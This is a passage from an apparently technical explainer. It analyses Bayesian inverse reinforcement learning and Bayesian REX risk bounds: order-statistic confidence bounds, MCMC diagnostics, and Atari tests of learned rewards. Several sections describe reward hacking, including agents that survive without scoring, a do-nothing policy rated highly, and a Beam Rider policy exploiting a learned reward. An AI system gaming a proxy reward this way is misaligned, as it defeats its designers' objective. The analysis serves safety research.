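The last weight vector, for example, gives the fast policy 0.6 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = 2. The fast policy's mean is twice the careful policy's, but its lower quantile is less than half the careful policy's.

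The mean can be computed without the whole list. The average of the five weight vectors is (0.864, −0.28), and the fast policy's value under that single reward is 0.864 × 30 − 0.28 × 20 = 20.3, the same as the average of its five values. The quantile cannot be computed this way, because the order of the rewards can change from one policy to the next. The careful policy does best under the second row, but a policy that never touched the grass would do best under the first, so each new policy needs its own sorted list.

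### The version that measures policy loss

Brown and Niekum apply the same idea to policy loss. They compute the loss under each sampled reward function, sort the results and take an upper quantile, such as the 0.95-VaR.

If the parcel robot can choose only between its two policies, the careful policy's losses under the five rewards, in table order, are 18.0, 22.0, 12.5, 4.2 and 0. Its loss is largest under the second reward, even though its own value is also highest there, because the fast policy gains even more from that reward. The 80% quantile of loss is 18.0 for the careful policy and 0 for the fast one, so the fast policy is better by that measure, while the careful policy is better by the lower quantile of value.

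Brown and Niekum give two reasons for using loss. Loss compares a policy with the best policy under each reward, not with the states the demonstrator visited, so it still works when the demonstrations are noisy or incomplete. It also averages over all possible starting states, including those where no demonstration began.

The Bayesian IRL sampler already computes optimal values at each step, so using them to calculate the loss adds little work. Bayesian REX doesn't compute them. Training a policy takes 10 hours per Atari reward, so finding the best policy for 9,750 rewards would take about 11 years on one GPU. The policy's value is therefore the only practical quantity to bound in the games.

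### A confidence bound on the quantile

The 950th smallest of 1,000 sampled losses estimates the 0.95-VaR, but the estimate varies somewhat between runs of the sampler. Brown and Niekum therefore report a loss slightly further up the sorted list, chosen to be at least as large as the true quantile with 95% confidence. This order-statistic bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

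Let ν be the true α-quantile of the loss, and let Y₁ ≤ … ≤ Y_N be the sorted losses. Each independent sample falls below ν with probability α, so the number B of samples below ν has a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). The k-th smallest loss is at or above ν exactly when at most k − 1 samples fall below it. Hence

P(Y_k ≥ ν) = P(B ≤ k − 1) = Σᵢ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

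The task is to find the smallest k for which this probability reaches the desired confidence. Brown and Niekum replace the binomial distribution with a normal one and obtain

k = ⌈Nα + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, Nα is 950 and the square root is 6.89. The formula gives 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

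The 961st loss is one place too low because Brown and Niekum let the sum run to k instead of k − 1. Their sum therefore also counts the case in which exactly k samples fall below ν, where Y_k is too small. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the rule with the sum ending at k − 1. The normal approximation then has + ½ in place of − ½ and selects the 962nd loss. An exact binomial calculation gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st loss and 95.7% for the 962nd. The error hardly matters with 1,000 samples, but it can matter more when there are few samples or the tail is long, because neighbouring losses can then be far apart.

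For a lower quantile of value, the same rule applies, counting up from the lowest value. With 1,000 values, a 95% lower confidence bound on the 0.05-VaR is the 39th lowest instead of the 50th. Brown and colleagues report the plain quantile in the Atari work, without this correction.

### The absolute worst case from feature counts

The absolute worst-case bound that Brown and Niekum use as a baseline takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts μ\*. The policy's loss under weights w is then w·d, where d = μ\* − μ(π) is the difference in feature counts. If the absolute values of the weights sum to one,

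w·d ≤ Σ |wⱼ||dⱼ| ≤ maxⱼ |dⱼ|.

The bound is therefore the largest single difference in feature counts, and the loss equals this bound when all the weight is on that feature, with the appropriate sign. An older bound by Abbeel and Ng uses the Euclidean length of d, which is never smaller.

If the parcel robot's demonstrator averages 25 parcels and 4 grass crossings a day, and the fast policy differs by 5 parcels and 16 crossings, the fast policy's worst-case loss is 16. This loss occurs under a reward of −1 per crossing and 0 per parcel. A demonstrator maximising that reward would have stayed in the depot instead of crossing the grass four times a day. The derivation assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, but the maximisation ranges over all rewards, including those under which the demonstrator clearly wasn't optimal.

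The bound also depends on how often a feature occurs rather than how much it matters. In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, the car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision. A harmless preference for the right-hand lane therefore produces a bigger difference in feature counts than a habit of hitting other cars, so the bound is a poor way to rank driving policies.

Even this pessimistic figure is not a guarantee in practice. The demonstrator's feature counts are averaged over a few complete demonstrations and may be quite inaccurate. The first step also fails if the demonstrator is suboptimal, because the loss relative to the best policy may then exceed w·d. Still, the calculation takes seconds, and a small result is informative because a policy that matches a good demonstrator on every feature cannot do much worse than that demonstrator under any linear reward over those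 features.

### Sampling error in the tail

The order-statistic rule assumes independent samples, and MCMC samples are not independent. Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, observe that people almost always report quantiles from MCMC without any estimate of simulation error. They derive an approximate standard error for a long chain of n draws,

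√(σ²/n) / f,

where f is the density of the values at the quantile. For a 5% quantile and independent draws, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95. Correlated draws add the covariances between positions in the chain, which usually makes σ² larger. Dividing by f matters for risk estimates, because values are sparse in a long tail. A small error in the fraction of samples below a point then becomes a large error in the point itself.

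The effective sample size expresses the effect of correlation as the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, stress that it varies among quantities computed from the same chain and is often lower for tail quantiles than for the mean. They propose reporting a "tail" effective sample size, the smaller of the values for the 5% and 95% quantiles, and generally recommend an effective sample size above 400.

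Their method also uses the effective sample size to compute an error interval for the quantile. If the 9,750 Atari samples were independent, there would be a 90% probability that the true 5% quantile lies between roughly the 4.7th and 5.4th percentiles of the sampled values. With an effective sample size of 400, the range widens to between the 3.5th and 7.2th. If a policy's sampled values are close together in this range, the reported quantile is stable, but if they fall from 5 to −300, it means very little.

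Replacing N with the effective sample size roughly adapts the order-statistic bound to correlated losses. Suppose 1,000 correlated losses contain as much information about the tail as 200 independent ones. For 200 losses, the exact rule selects the 196th, which corresponds to about the 980th of 1,000 instead of the 962nd that the rule would select if all 1,000 were independent.

With too few samples, no bound is available. The largest of N independent losses lies above the α-quantile with probability 1 − αᴺ. This is the simplest case of Wilks' formula, which *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses to choose sample sizes for measuring contamination. For 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 59 samples for the 0.95-VaR and 299 for the 0.99-VaR. In their gridworld runs, Brown and Niekum took 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100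 and kept every 20th, which left 495 samples. Their formula gives the 478th-smallest loss as the bound for the 0.95-VaR and the 494th-smallest for the 0.99-VaR, which leaves only one sampled loss above the 0.99-VaR bound.

### Chains that have not mixed

Effective sample size is itself an estimate. A chain that has sampled only one of two separate clusters of rewards may look well mixed, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that the estimate from a single chain can then be far too high. They recommend running at least four chains from different starting points.

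The usual check on several chains is R̂, which compares the spread of all the pooled draws with the typical spread inside one chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree. But the traditional version can miss a chain that has failed to explore the tails, the failure that matters for a worst case. Vehtari and colleagues simulated this with four chains of 1,000 draws, giving one chain only a third of the variance of the others. In all 1,000 repetitions, the old R̂ stayed well below 1.1, long the customary threshold. Their replacement works with ranks and also tests each draw's distance from the median, which exposes a chain that stays too close to the middle. They advise using the samples only if the new R̂ is below 1.01.

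The published algorithm for Bayesian REX runs one chain from one random start, so there are no other chains to compare it with, although running four would add little computation. It makes sense to apply the diagnostics to the list of policy values WΦ_π as well as to the individual weights. They have to be repeated for each policy, because the value of a policy with unusual feature counts may depend mostly on a combination of weights along which the sampler moves slowly, even if every individual weight passes the diagnostics.

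### Noisy feature counts

Only more episodes, not more reward samples, reduce the error in the estimated feature counts Φ_π. If the estimate is off by e, the value under a reward with weights w is off by w·e, and e is the same for every sampled reward.

Under the last reward in the table, the careful robot's three days scored 4.4, 4.0 and 6.0. Their average is the reported 4.8, with a standard error of 0.6. With 100 days that varied by the same amount, the standard error would be about 0.1. The same calculation works for any reward near the lower quantile, and it shows whether the gap between two policies is larger than the noise.

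Rare events are harder to capture in sampled episodes. If a policy causes an accident in one episode out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 episodes contain none. The accident's estimated feature count is then zero, so even a reward that severely penalizes accidents doesn't lower the policy's estimated value, and neither the predicted mean nor the lower quantile reflects the risk.

### From a posterior quantile to a guarantee

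Brown and colleagues state their formal target as a lower bound ĝ, computed from the policy and the data, that satisfies

Pr(g(π, R\*) ≥ ĝ(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here R\* is the true reward and g is a measure of performance, such as the policy's value. The procedure computes the δ-quantile of the posterior. Whether this quantile meets the target depends on what the probability refers to.

In the earlier example with ten rewards, the long route had a 20% quantile of 8 but a value of −22 under one reward. If the ten rewards are equally common among robot owners, the long route is worth at least 8 for nine owners out of ten, which is better than the 80% required. For the tenth owner that claim is false, and repeating the calculation won't change this. The guarantee covers the population of owners, not each individual owner. If most of the robots go to people beside busy loading bays, it fails for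 the population too.

Suppose the true reward is drawn from the prior and a person then produces data exactly as the likelihood describes. Given the data, the true reward follows the posterior, so the policy's true value falls below its posterior δ-quantile with probability at most δ. This holds for every possible data set and therefore also on average. It still holds if someone uses the same data to pick the policy with the best lower quantile, because the argument applies to whichever policy is chosen from the data. The guarantee does not cover errors in the feature counts, since picking the best of many noisy estimates favours policies whose errors raise their estimates.

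The argument needs all of the following:

- The features can express the true reward, on the same scale as the samples.
- The prior reflects how often different rewards occur.
- The likelihood, including β, describes how the person really produced the data.
- The sampler has covered the posterior, with enough draws in the tail.
- The feature counts match what the policy will do in use.

Brown and colleagues list accurate preferences, good features and rapid mixing, but not the prior or β. Both are weak points in the Atari work, because the prior was there to help training and nobody fitted β to the judge.

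These assumptions matter far more than adjusting the rank slightly. If the model is right, the true loss behaves like one more draw from the posterior. It is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when ranked with N independent draws, so it is at or below the k-th smallest of them with probability k/(N + 1). With 1,000 draws, that probability is 94.9% for the unadjusted 950th smallest loss and 96.1% for the 962nd. A wrong β can reduce the probability much more. When Brown and Niekum assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator but gave the learner noisy demonstrations, their 95% confidence bounds often fell below the true loss.

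## Checking the predictions against true scores in Atari games

Video games are convenient for testing these estimates because an experimenter can hide the score from the learner and then use it to check the predictions. Brown and colleagues did this in 2020 with five Atari games. In Beam Rider and Space Invaders the player shoots enemy ships or aliens, in Seaquest the player steers a submarine among sharks, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Enduro is a car race in which the player gains a point for passing a car and loses a point for being passed.

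### Four policies of known quality in each game

For each game, the researchers fitted a posterior to 12 ranked demonstrations with Bayesian REX. They also trained a separate agent on the true score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and saved copies of its policy, labeled A to D, after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates. In Enduro, the agent earned no points until much later, so they used copies from 3,125, 3,425, 3,900 and 4,875 updates. They compared each copy's predicted mean and 0.05-VaR with its average score.

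| Game | Policy | Average score | Episode length (steps) | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| | B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| | C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| | D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 202.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | B | 15.8 | 608.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| | C | 27.7 | 849.3 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
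| | D | 41.2 | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | A | 7.3 | 3,322.4 | 324.7 | 48.2 |
| | B | 26.0 | 3,322.4 | 328.9 | 52.0 |
| | C | 145.0 | 3,389.0 | 424.5 | 135.8 |
| | D | 199.8 | 3,888.2 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | A | 338.6 | 1,077.8 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| | B | 827.2 | 2,214.1 | 53.6 | 24.1 |
| | C | 872.2 | 2,248.5 | 56.0 | 25.4 |
| | D | 887.6 | 2,264.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | A | 195.3 | 550.1 | 45.1 | 20.6 |
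| | B | 436.0 | 725.7 | 108.9 | 48.7 |
| | C | 575.2 | 870.6 | 148.7 | 63.6 |
| | D | 598.2 | 848.2 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

Eight of the 20 policies score higher than the best demonstration for their game, so the test includes some play that is better than anything in the training data. The best demonstrations scored 1,332 points in Beam Rider, 32 in Breakout, 84 in Enduro and 600 in both Seaquest and Space Invaders. But the demonstrations also come from PPO agents trained on the true score, so the test policies probably play in much the same style.

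### Episode length orders the policies almost as well

Four policies make six pairs per game, or 30 across the five games. The predicted mean and the lower quantile each put 29 of them in the same order as the true score. Both misorder the same pair, C and D in Seaquest, whose scores differ by less than 2%. The agreement is not luck, because randomly shuffling the four policies in every game would put all four in the right order in at least four of the five games only about once in 69,000 attempts.

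But episode length alone orders 28 of the 30 pairs correctly, nearly as well as a posterior over 64 learned features, even though it contains no information about what happened in the game. It ties on A and B in Enduro and gets C and D in Space Invaders wrong. Better agents tend to survive longer in these games, and under a reward that is positive at most steps, a longer episode has a higher total. Brown and colleagues noticed the correlation, which prompted them to test a policy that does nothing.

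The predicted mean and episode length disagree on only three pairs. The mean is right about two of them, by margins of about 1%, and length is right about the third, which is in Seaquest. This is very little evidence that the posterior has captured more than survival.

The sizes of the differences are more encouraging than the count. In Enduro, policy C's episodes are only 2% longer than B's, but its predicted mean is 29% higher and its true score is more than five times as high. Average predicted reward per step, which is the predicted mean divided by the episode length, also gives the correct order for 29 of the 30 pairs. Dividing by episode length works less well for the lower quantile. In Breakout, it puts the best policy, D, below C and about level with B.

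Dividing by episode length may not remove all of its effect. When the researchers plotted the learned features for Breakout, many seemed to track how much time had passed. If the reward at each step grows as the game goes on, longer episodes also have a higher average reward per step.

The results for A to D also don't show whether the quantile is worth computing, because the mean and the quantile give the same order for all 30 pairs. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the quantile is between 42% and 46% of the mean for every policy. One would expect such a nearly constant ratio if the better policies collected more of the same features in the same proportions.

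### An agent trained only to survive

In *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown (2020) reports an experiment that helps judge the length problem, although he ran it to check a different reward learning method. He trained a PPO agent with a reward of +1 at every step, so its only goal was a long episode. The agent averaged about 5,584 points in Beam Rider, 69 in Breakout and 624 in Space Invaders, each more than the average demonstration in that experiment. It scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest.

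In Seaquest, episode length orders all six pairs of checkpoints correctly, yet an agent trained to maximise length learned nothing useful. The checkpoints come from an agent that was pursuing points and stayed alive as a by-product. The link between survival and score disappears when an agent pursues survival directly. A reward function can therefore rank partly trained agents perfectly and still be a bad objective.

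Brown's explanation for the two failures is that an agent in these games can make the episode arbitrarily long by doing nothing. This doesn't fit the 2020 figures for Enduro, in which an idle car's episode ends after 3,322 steps, so the agent may have failed in that game for another reason.

### The 2019 version of the test

In their 2019 workshop paper, Brown and Niekum ran the test in the same games and at the same stages of training. They trained the features on the ranking alone, used 30 episodes per policy, and did not restrict the return of the worst demonstration. The predicted mean ordered 27 of the 30 pairs correctly. The lower quantile ordered 25 correctly, with one tie and four errors. Length again ordered 28 correctly, more than either.

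The mean and the quantile ranked two pairs of policies in opposite orders (C and D in Enduro, B and D in Seaquest), and the mean was right both times. In Enduro, the quantile was also lowest for the policy with the highest true score of the six evaluated, 570 points. The researchers had trained this policy on a learned reward.

Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings and proposed adding more training tasks, and the 2020 version added them. Better features are a plausible reason for the improvement to 29 pairs, but the prior, the normalisation of the weights and the number of episodes also changed. The researchers had also seen how the method performed in these five games before they revised it, so the 2020 test was not entirely independent of the earlier results.

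### Human play with the length held fixed

Comparing runs of the same duration deals with length more directly. One of the researchers played Beam Rider and Enduro in several deliberately different ways. Every run lasted 1,000 steps in Beam Rider and 3,325 in Enduro.

| Game | Style of play | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| | Bad, but trying | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
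| | Moves and shoots, but avoids hitting enemies | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| | Never shoots and seeks enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| | Passes cars, then lets them pass | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| | Stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| | Rams other cars at speed | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

Both estimates correctly order every pair of runs with different scores. The third Beam Rider run is the hardest case because it superficially resembles real play, but the posterior still gives it a lower value than a clumsy but genuine attempt to play. All the runs in a game are equally long, so survival time can't explain these results, which are the paper's best evidence that the learned reward responds to what the player does.

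The evidence is still thin, with only one run of each style and one player, who knew what the test was for. The predictions for the human runs also look worse when compared with those for the checkpoints. In Enduro, the good run earned 177 points and checkpoint A earned 7.3 in almost exactly the same number of steps, but the good run has a much lower predicted mean (246.7 against 324.7). The good run's lower quantile is −113.2, which is below both checkpoint A's 48.2 and the −31.7 of a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, the good human run earned points about three times as fast as checkpoint A but has the same predicted reward per step.

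If both sets of figures come from the same posterior, as the paper implies, the method ranks agents against each other and human runs against each other much better than it ranks agents against human runs. This may be because human play and PPO play produce different feature values for reasons unrelated to skill, and the 12 demonstrations contained only PPO play.

### Hiding in Space Invaders

The human runs in Space Invaders had different lengths, and the result was much worse. The researchers then left out the shortest run and repeated the calculation using only the first 600 steps of each of the others.

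| Style of play | Score, full run | Steps | Mean, full run | 0.05-VaR, full run | Mean, 600 steps | 0.05-VaR, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Every other (shoots two columns of aliens) | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| Hold 'n fire (shoots without dodging) | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoot shelters (destroys its own cover) | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
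| Flee (dodges without shooting) | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Hide (stays behind a barrier) | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Miss (shoots but avoids hitting aliens) | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Pessimal (seeks enemy bullets) | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | −13.2 | – | – |

Over the full runs, the policy that hides has a higher predicted mean than the policy that shoots every other column, although hiding scored 0 and shooting scored 315. The predicted quantile is also higher for hiding, by an even larger ratio. In 27 of the 28 possible pairs of runs, the longer run has the higher predicted mean, so the predictions in this game mostly measured how long a run lasted.

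Among the seven runs in both comparisons, 18 pairs have different scores. The mean orders 10 of these pairs correctly over the full runs and 17 over the first 600 steps, while the quantile orders 10 and then 16 correctly. Over the first 600 steps, both still wrongly rank "hold 'n fire" above "every other".

That may not be an error. The published scores for the shortened runs are those of the full runs. "Hold 'n fire" lasted only 638 steps, so it had probably earned most of its 210 points by step 600, while "every other" had another 128 steps to collect part of its 315. A fair comparison would count only the points from the first 600 steps.

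The quantile's other error is to place hiding slightly above shooting the shelters, a pair that the mean gets right.

### Policies trained on the learned reward

Checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score are fairly easy cases, because their training didn't push them to exploit mistakes in the learned reward. Brown and colleagues also evaluated policies they had trained on the learned reward itself, using either the average of the sampled rewards or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, which is the single most probable one.

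| Game | Policy trained on | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | MAP reward | 395.2 | 113.3 | 133.6 | 3,355.7 |
| | Mean reward | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 496.7 | 7,249.4 |
| Space Invaders | MAP reward | 360.2 | 145.0 | 928.0 | 1,629.5 |
| | Mean reward | 417.4 | 171.7 | 1,143.7 | 1,885.7 |
| Beam Rider, first 2,000 steps | True score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 | 2,000 |
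| | MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 | 2,000 |
| | An earlier learned reward | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |

In Enduro, both estimates place the MAP policy between B and C and the mean policy well above D, which matches their true scores. The mean policy scored almost six times as high as the best demonstration, so the predictions kept the right order far outside the range of the training data. The order is also correct in Space Invaders. However, ranking by length would have produced the same order in both games, and a policy trained to maximise the mean reward was always likely to have a high predicted mean. The rise in true scores is more informative. True scores rose just as impressively in Breakout, but the MAP policy's lower quantile was very poor.

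Beam Rider is the only game in which the researchers compared such policies over equal lengths. The policy in the last row comes from an earlier version of the method and had learned to alternate between pressing left and right. This keeps the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it survives for a very long time but scores almost nothing. Both estimates correctly rank it last.

But the predictions put the other two policies in the wrong order. The imitation policy earned less than a third as many points as the one trained on the true score, but its predicted mean and lower quantile are both nearly twice as high. In full games the imitation policy averages more than 5,000 points, apparently because it survives for about 11,000 steps, not because it scores quickly. So the posterior can undervalue fast scoring even when length is equal, and here the lower quantile did not reveal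 the error.

The 2019 results contain an even larger error of this kind. Brown and Niekum trained a Beam Rider policy on the mean reward, and its lower quantile was 61.2, more than six times checkpoint D's 9.6. But the policy scored 879 points in the game, while D scored 2,619. A lower quantile is useful against reward hacking only if some of the sampled rewards penalize the behaviour. When nearly all of them share a mistake, the lower quantile rises with the rest of the distribution.

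### Swapped labels and other inconsistencies

The published tables are inconsistent about which scores belong to the mean policy and which to the MAP policy. The main results table in the 2020 paper lists Enduro scores of 487.7 for the mean reward and 135.0 for the MAP reward, but two appendix tables swap them. The same swap occurs in all five games. The appendix text on Enduro describes the MAP policy as more than twice as good as D and the mean policy as between B and C, which is the reverse of the table it discusses.

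The main table is probably right, because it agrees with the separate policy evaluations for Enduro and Space Invaders and with the Seaquest evaluations in the comparison with reward ensembles. The label swap doesn't affect the check of the predictions, since each row keeps a policy's prediction and score together, but it does affect which reward looks better to train on. The mean reward gives the higher score in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders with the main table's labels, and the lower score in all three with the appendix labels.

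Other slips are easier to resolve:

- The caption for the shortened Space Invaders runs gives 6,000 steps, but the text and the table give 600, and none of the full runs reached 1,300. The list of tables in the dissertation by Brown repeats the 6,000.
- The Enduro caption lists the training stages of the other four games, while the text explains why Enduro needed later ones.
- One table gives the Beam Rider MAP policy an average episode of 11,033 steps and another gives 708. The shorter figure is hard to square with a test that used the policy's first 2,000 steps.

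### Limits of a ranking test

Predictions can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how much better one policy is than another. In Enduro, policy D's predicted mean is 1.6 times policy A's, but its true score is 27 times as high. In Space Invaders, the predicted ratio is 3.3 and the true ratio is 3.1. Nobody could have known in advance which game's predicted ratio would be close to the true one.

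These experiments also cannot show whether the true value lies above the 0.05-VaR 95% of the time, as it should. The game score and the quantile are on different scales, so a direct comparison cannot establish whether a bound has failed. Even with a common scale, each game has just one true reward, and errors in its posterior affect all the policies in that game. Five games therefore amount to roughly five independent trials. If the bounds failed 20% of the time, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing no failures in five trials. Testing coverage requires many more true rewards, so researchers usually do it in small simulated problems.

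Brown and Niekum plotted the predicted distributions next to the distributions of actual scores and found roughly similar shapes. This comparison doesn't test coverage either, because uncertainty about the reward and randomness in individual games can produce similar shapes by coincidence.

The test also doesn't measure rare failures. In the 2019 results, checkpoint D averaged 2,619 points in Beam Rider but scored only 852 in the worst of 30 games. Comparing averages hides such games, and even rarer failures may not occur in the recorded episodes.

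### Designing a harder test

Controlling for length is the simplest improvement. An experimenter can cut all episodes to the same number of steps and count only the points from those steps. If the later stages of the game matter, it is better to look for policies with similar episode lengths and different scores, like A and B in Enduro. Reporting the length baseline next to the predictions takes little extra work and would have made the weakness of the 30 pairs obvious.

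Testing whether the quantile adds anything to the mean requires pairs of policies that the two rank differently. Evaluating another policy takes little compute, so one could evaluate several hundred, pick the pairs with the strongest disagreement, and only then look up their true scores.

The policies should also come from more than one source. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tests a learned reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. A similar test for a posterior would train each agent on a single sampled reward, so that the agent exploits that reward's errors. The paper also cites a finding that a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately for inputs it rated more highly. A good test would therefore include many policies with high predicted values, where errors are likely to be larger and more harmful.

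The procedure needs repeating with different sets of demonstrations, several runs of the sampler, and human rankings that contain mistakes, using settings chosen before anyone looks at the scores. Published repeats of the A to D test are hard to find, and the evidence still comes mainly from the group that developed the method.

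## Why a policy can have a high mean and a poor lower quantile

The predicted mean and the lower quantile never conflicted for the four checkpoints in each Atari game, but they did for a No-Op policy, which takes the "do nothing" action at every step. Brown and colleagues evaluated this policy to test their suspicion that the learned reward included a small positive amount for every step survived. When the player loses a ship in Beam Rider, no new enemies appear until the player moves, so an idle game can continue until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps.

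The No-Op policy scored 0 and had a predicted mean of 102.5. Checkpoint D, the best of the four partly trained agents, scored 2,586.7 and had a predicted mean of 57.6, so anyone choosing by the mean would pick No-Op. The lower quantile reverses the order, with −1,557.1 for No-Op and 31.5 for D.

### How a small doubt about each step adds up

A policy's value under reward weights w is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π is the vector of its feature counts. If an episode lasts T steps and f is the average feature vector per step, then Φ_π = T·f and the value is T·(w·f). If w·f has mean m and standard deviation s over the reward posterior, the policy's value has mean T·m and standard deviation T·s.

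The mean and standard deviation of a policy's return both grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, because each sampled reward applies the same weights to every step. If an episode has 99,994 idle steps, a sampled reward that subtracts 0.01 for one of them subtracts 0.01 for all of them. If the errors were independent from step to step, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would grow only in proportion to √T.

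In a normal distribution, the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. For No-Op, the gap between the two is 102.5 + 1,557.1 = 1,659.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 1,009. Dividing the mean and standard deviation by the number of steps gives about 0.001 and 0.01 per step. If the errors had been independent across steps, the standard deviation over the whole episode would have been about 3 and the lower quantile about 97, so close to the mean that No-Op would not have looked risky.

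The same calculation for D gives 0.019 ± 0.005 per step. A No-Op step has about a nineteenth of the predicted reward of a D step and twice the uncertainty. No-Op has the higher mean only because its episode is 34 times as long. If all its steps are alike, cutting the episode to D's 2,965 steps would reduce its mean to 3.0 and give a lower quantile of −46. Ranking by mean alone would then place No-Op below even checkpoint A, whose mean is 17.1.

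For an episode of T steps whose reward has mean m and standard deviation s per step, the lower quantile is T·(m − 1.645s). It is negative when m is less than 1.645s, and T affects only its magnitude. The sign matters because a policy receives zero reward after the game ends. If the lower quantile is negative, ending the game sooner would raise it.

| Game | Policy | Steps | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR | Per 1,000 steps (mean ± SD) | Mean ÷ SD |
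|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 19.4 ± 5.4 | 3.6 |
| | No-Op | 99,994.0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 1.0 ± 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Breakout | D | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 13.6 ± 4.6 | 3.0 |
| | MAP | 8,780.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 11.2 ± 32.4 | 0.3 |
| | No-Op | 7,000.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 ± 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Seaquest | D | 2,264.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 ± 8.2 | 3.0 |
| | No-Op | 99,994.0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 24.7 ± 9.9 | 2.5 |
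| Enduro | D | 3,888.2 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 135.3 ± 52.1 | 2.6 |
| | No-Op | 3,322.0 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 74.0 ± 50.8 | 1.5 |
| Space Invaders | D | 848.2 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 177.4 ± 62.1 | 2.9 |
| | No-Op | 504.0 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 37.3 ± 18.1 | 2.1 |

The last two columns use the normal approximation for the standard deviation. No-Op scored 0 in all five games. In Enduro and Space Invaders, its predicted mean is already lower than any checkpoint's, because an idle car falls behind and loses the race and an idle ship is soon hit. (The captions of the two published tables describe its mean as high, but the figures in the tables contradict this.) The lower quantile is needed to identify No-Op as a poor policy only in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, where its mean is higher than D's.

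### Where the approximation can mislead

If f stays the same, the lower quantile grows in proportion to T for any shape of distribution. The standard deviation and the threshold of 1.645, however, assume a normal distribution, which the published mean and 5% quantile cannot confirm. Under a normal distribution, about 46% of the sampled rewards would give the Beam Rider No-Op policy a negative value. Suppose instead that 90% of the rewards gave it a value of 287 and the other 10% gave it −1,557. The mean and the 5% quantile would be exactly as published, but only 10% of the rewards would give the policy a negative value. A histogram of the sampled values would show the shape of the distribution.

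Steps may also differ between the early and late parts of a long episode. Some of the learned features in Breakout seem to track elapsed time, so the average step of a 9,000-step game may not resemble the average step of its first 1,000. Recomputing f for successive stretches of the episode would show whether the reward per step drifts, which can't be seen by rescaling the published totals, as in the calculation for 2,965 steps above.

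### Unfamiliar behaviour widens the spread

The uncertainty per step depends on how closely the policy's features resemble those in the demonstrations. In Bayesian REX, the likelihood and the prior depend on the weights w only through the returns of the 12 demonstrations, which involve at most 12 directions in the 64-dimensional weight space. In the remaining 52 or more directions, the data affect the weights only because w has a fixed length. So for every reward that adds some amount to a policy's value through these directions, an equally probable reward subtracts the same amount.

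Any part of a policy's feature counts that lies in those free directions therefore widens the distribution of the policy's value without changing the mean. An idle Beam Rider game, which presumably has no enemies on the screen for most of its length, fits this description well because its mean reward per step is almost zero and its spread is large.

This also casts doubt on the mean of 102.5. The sampler takes such short steps that, in a free direction, the whole chain may contain only about 75 independent draws. With a standard deviation of 1,009, the standard error of the mean would then be about 115, which is larger than the mean. These figures are rough because rejected proposals slow the chain and the constraints on the other weights can speed it up. Still, a second chain might well have given the idle policy a negative mean, and the best-known disagreement between the two estimates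 would then have disappeared.

Work on other kinds of reward uncertainty interprets disagreement similarly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses disagreement among three reward models as a proxy for how far an input is from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread of an ensemble of value estimates and attributes it to sparse data or conflicting learning signals. Estimates can disagree for any of these reasons without the behaviour being bad.

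### A good policy with a terrible tail

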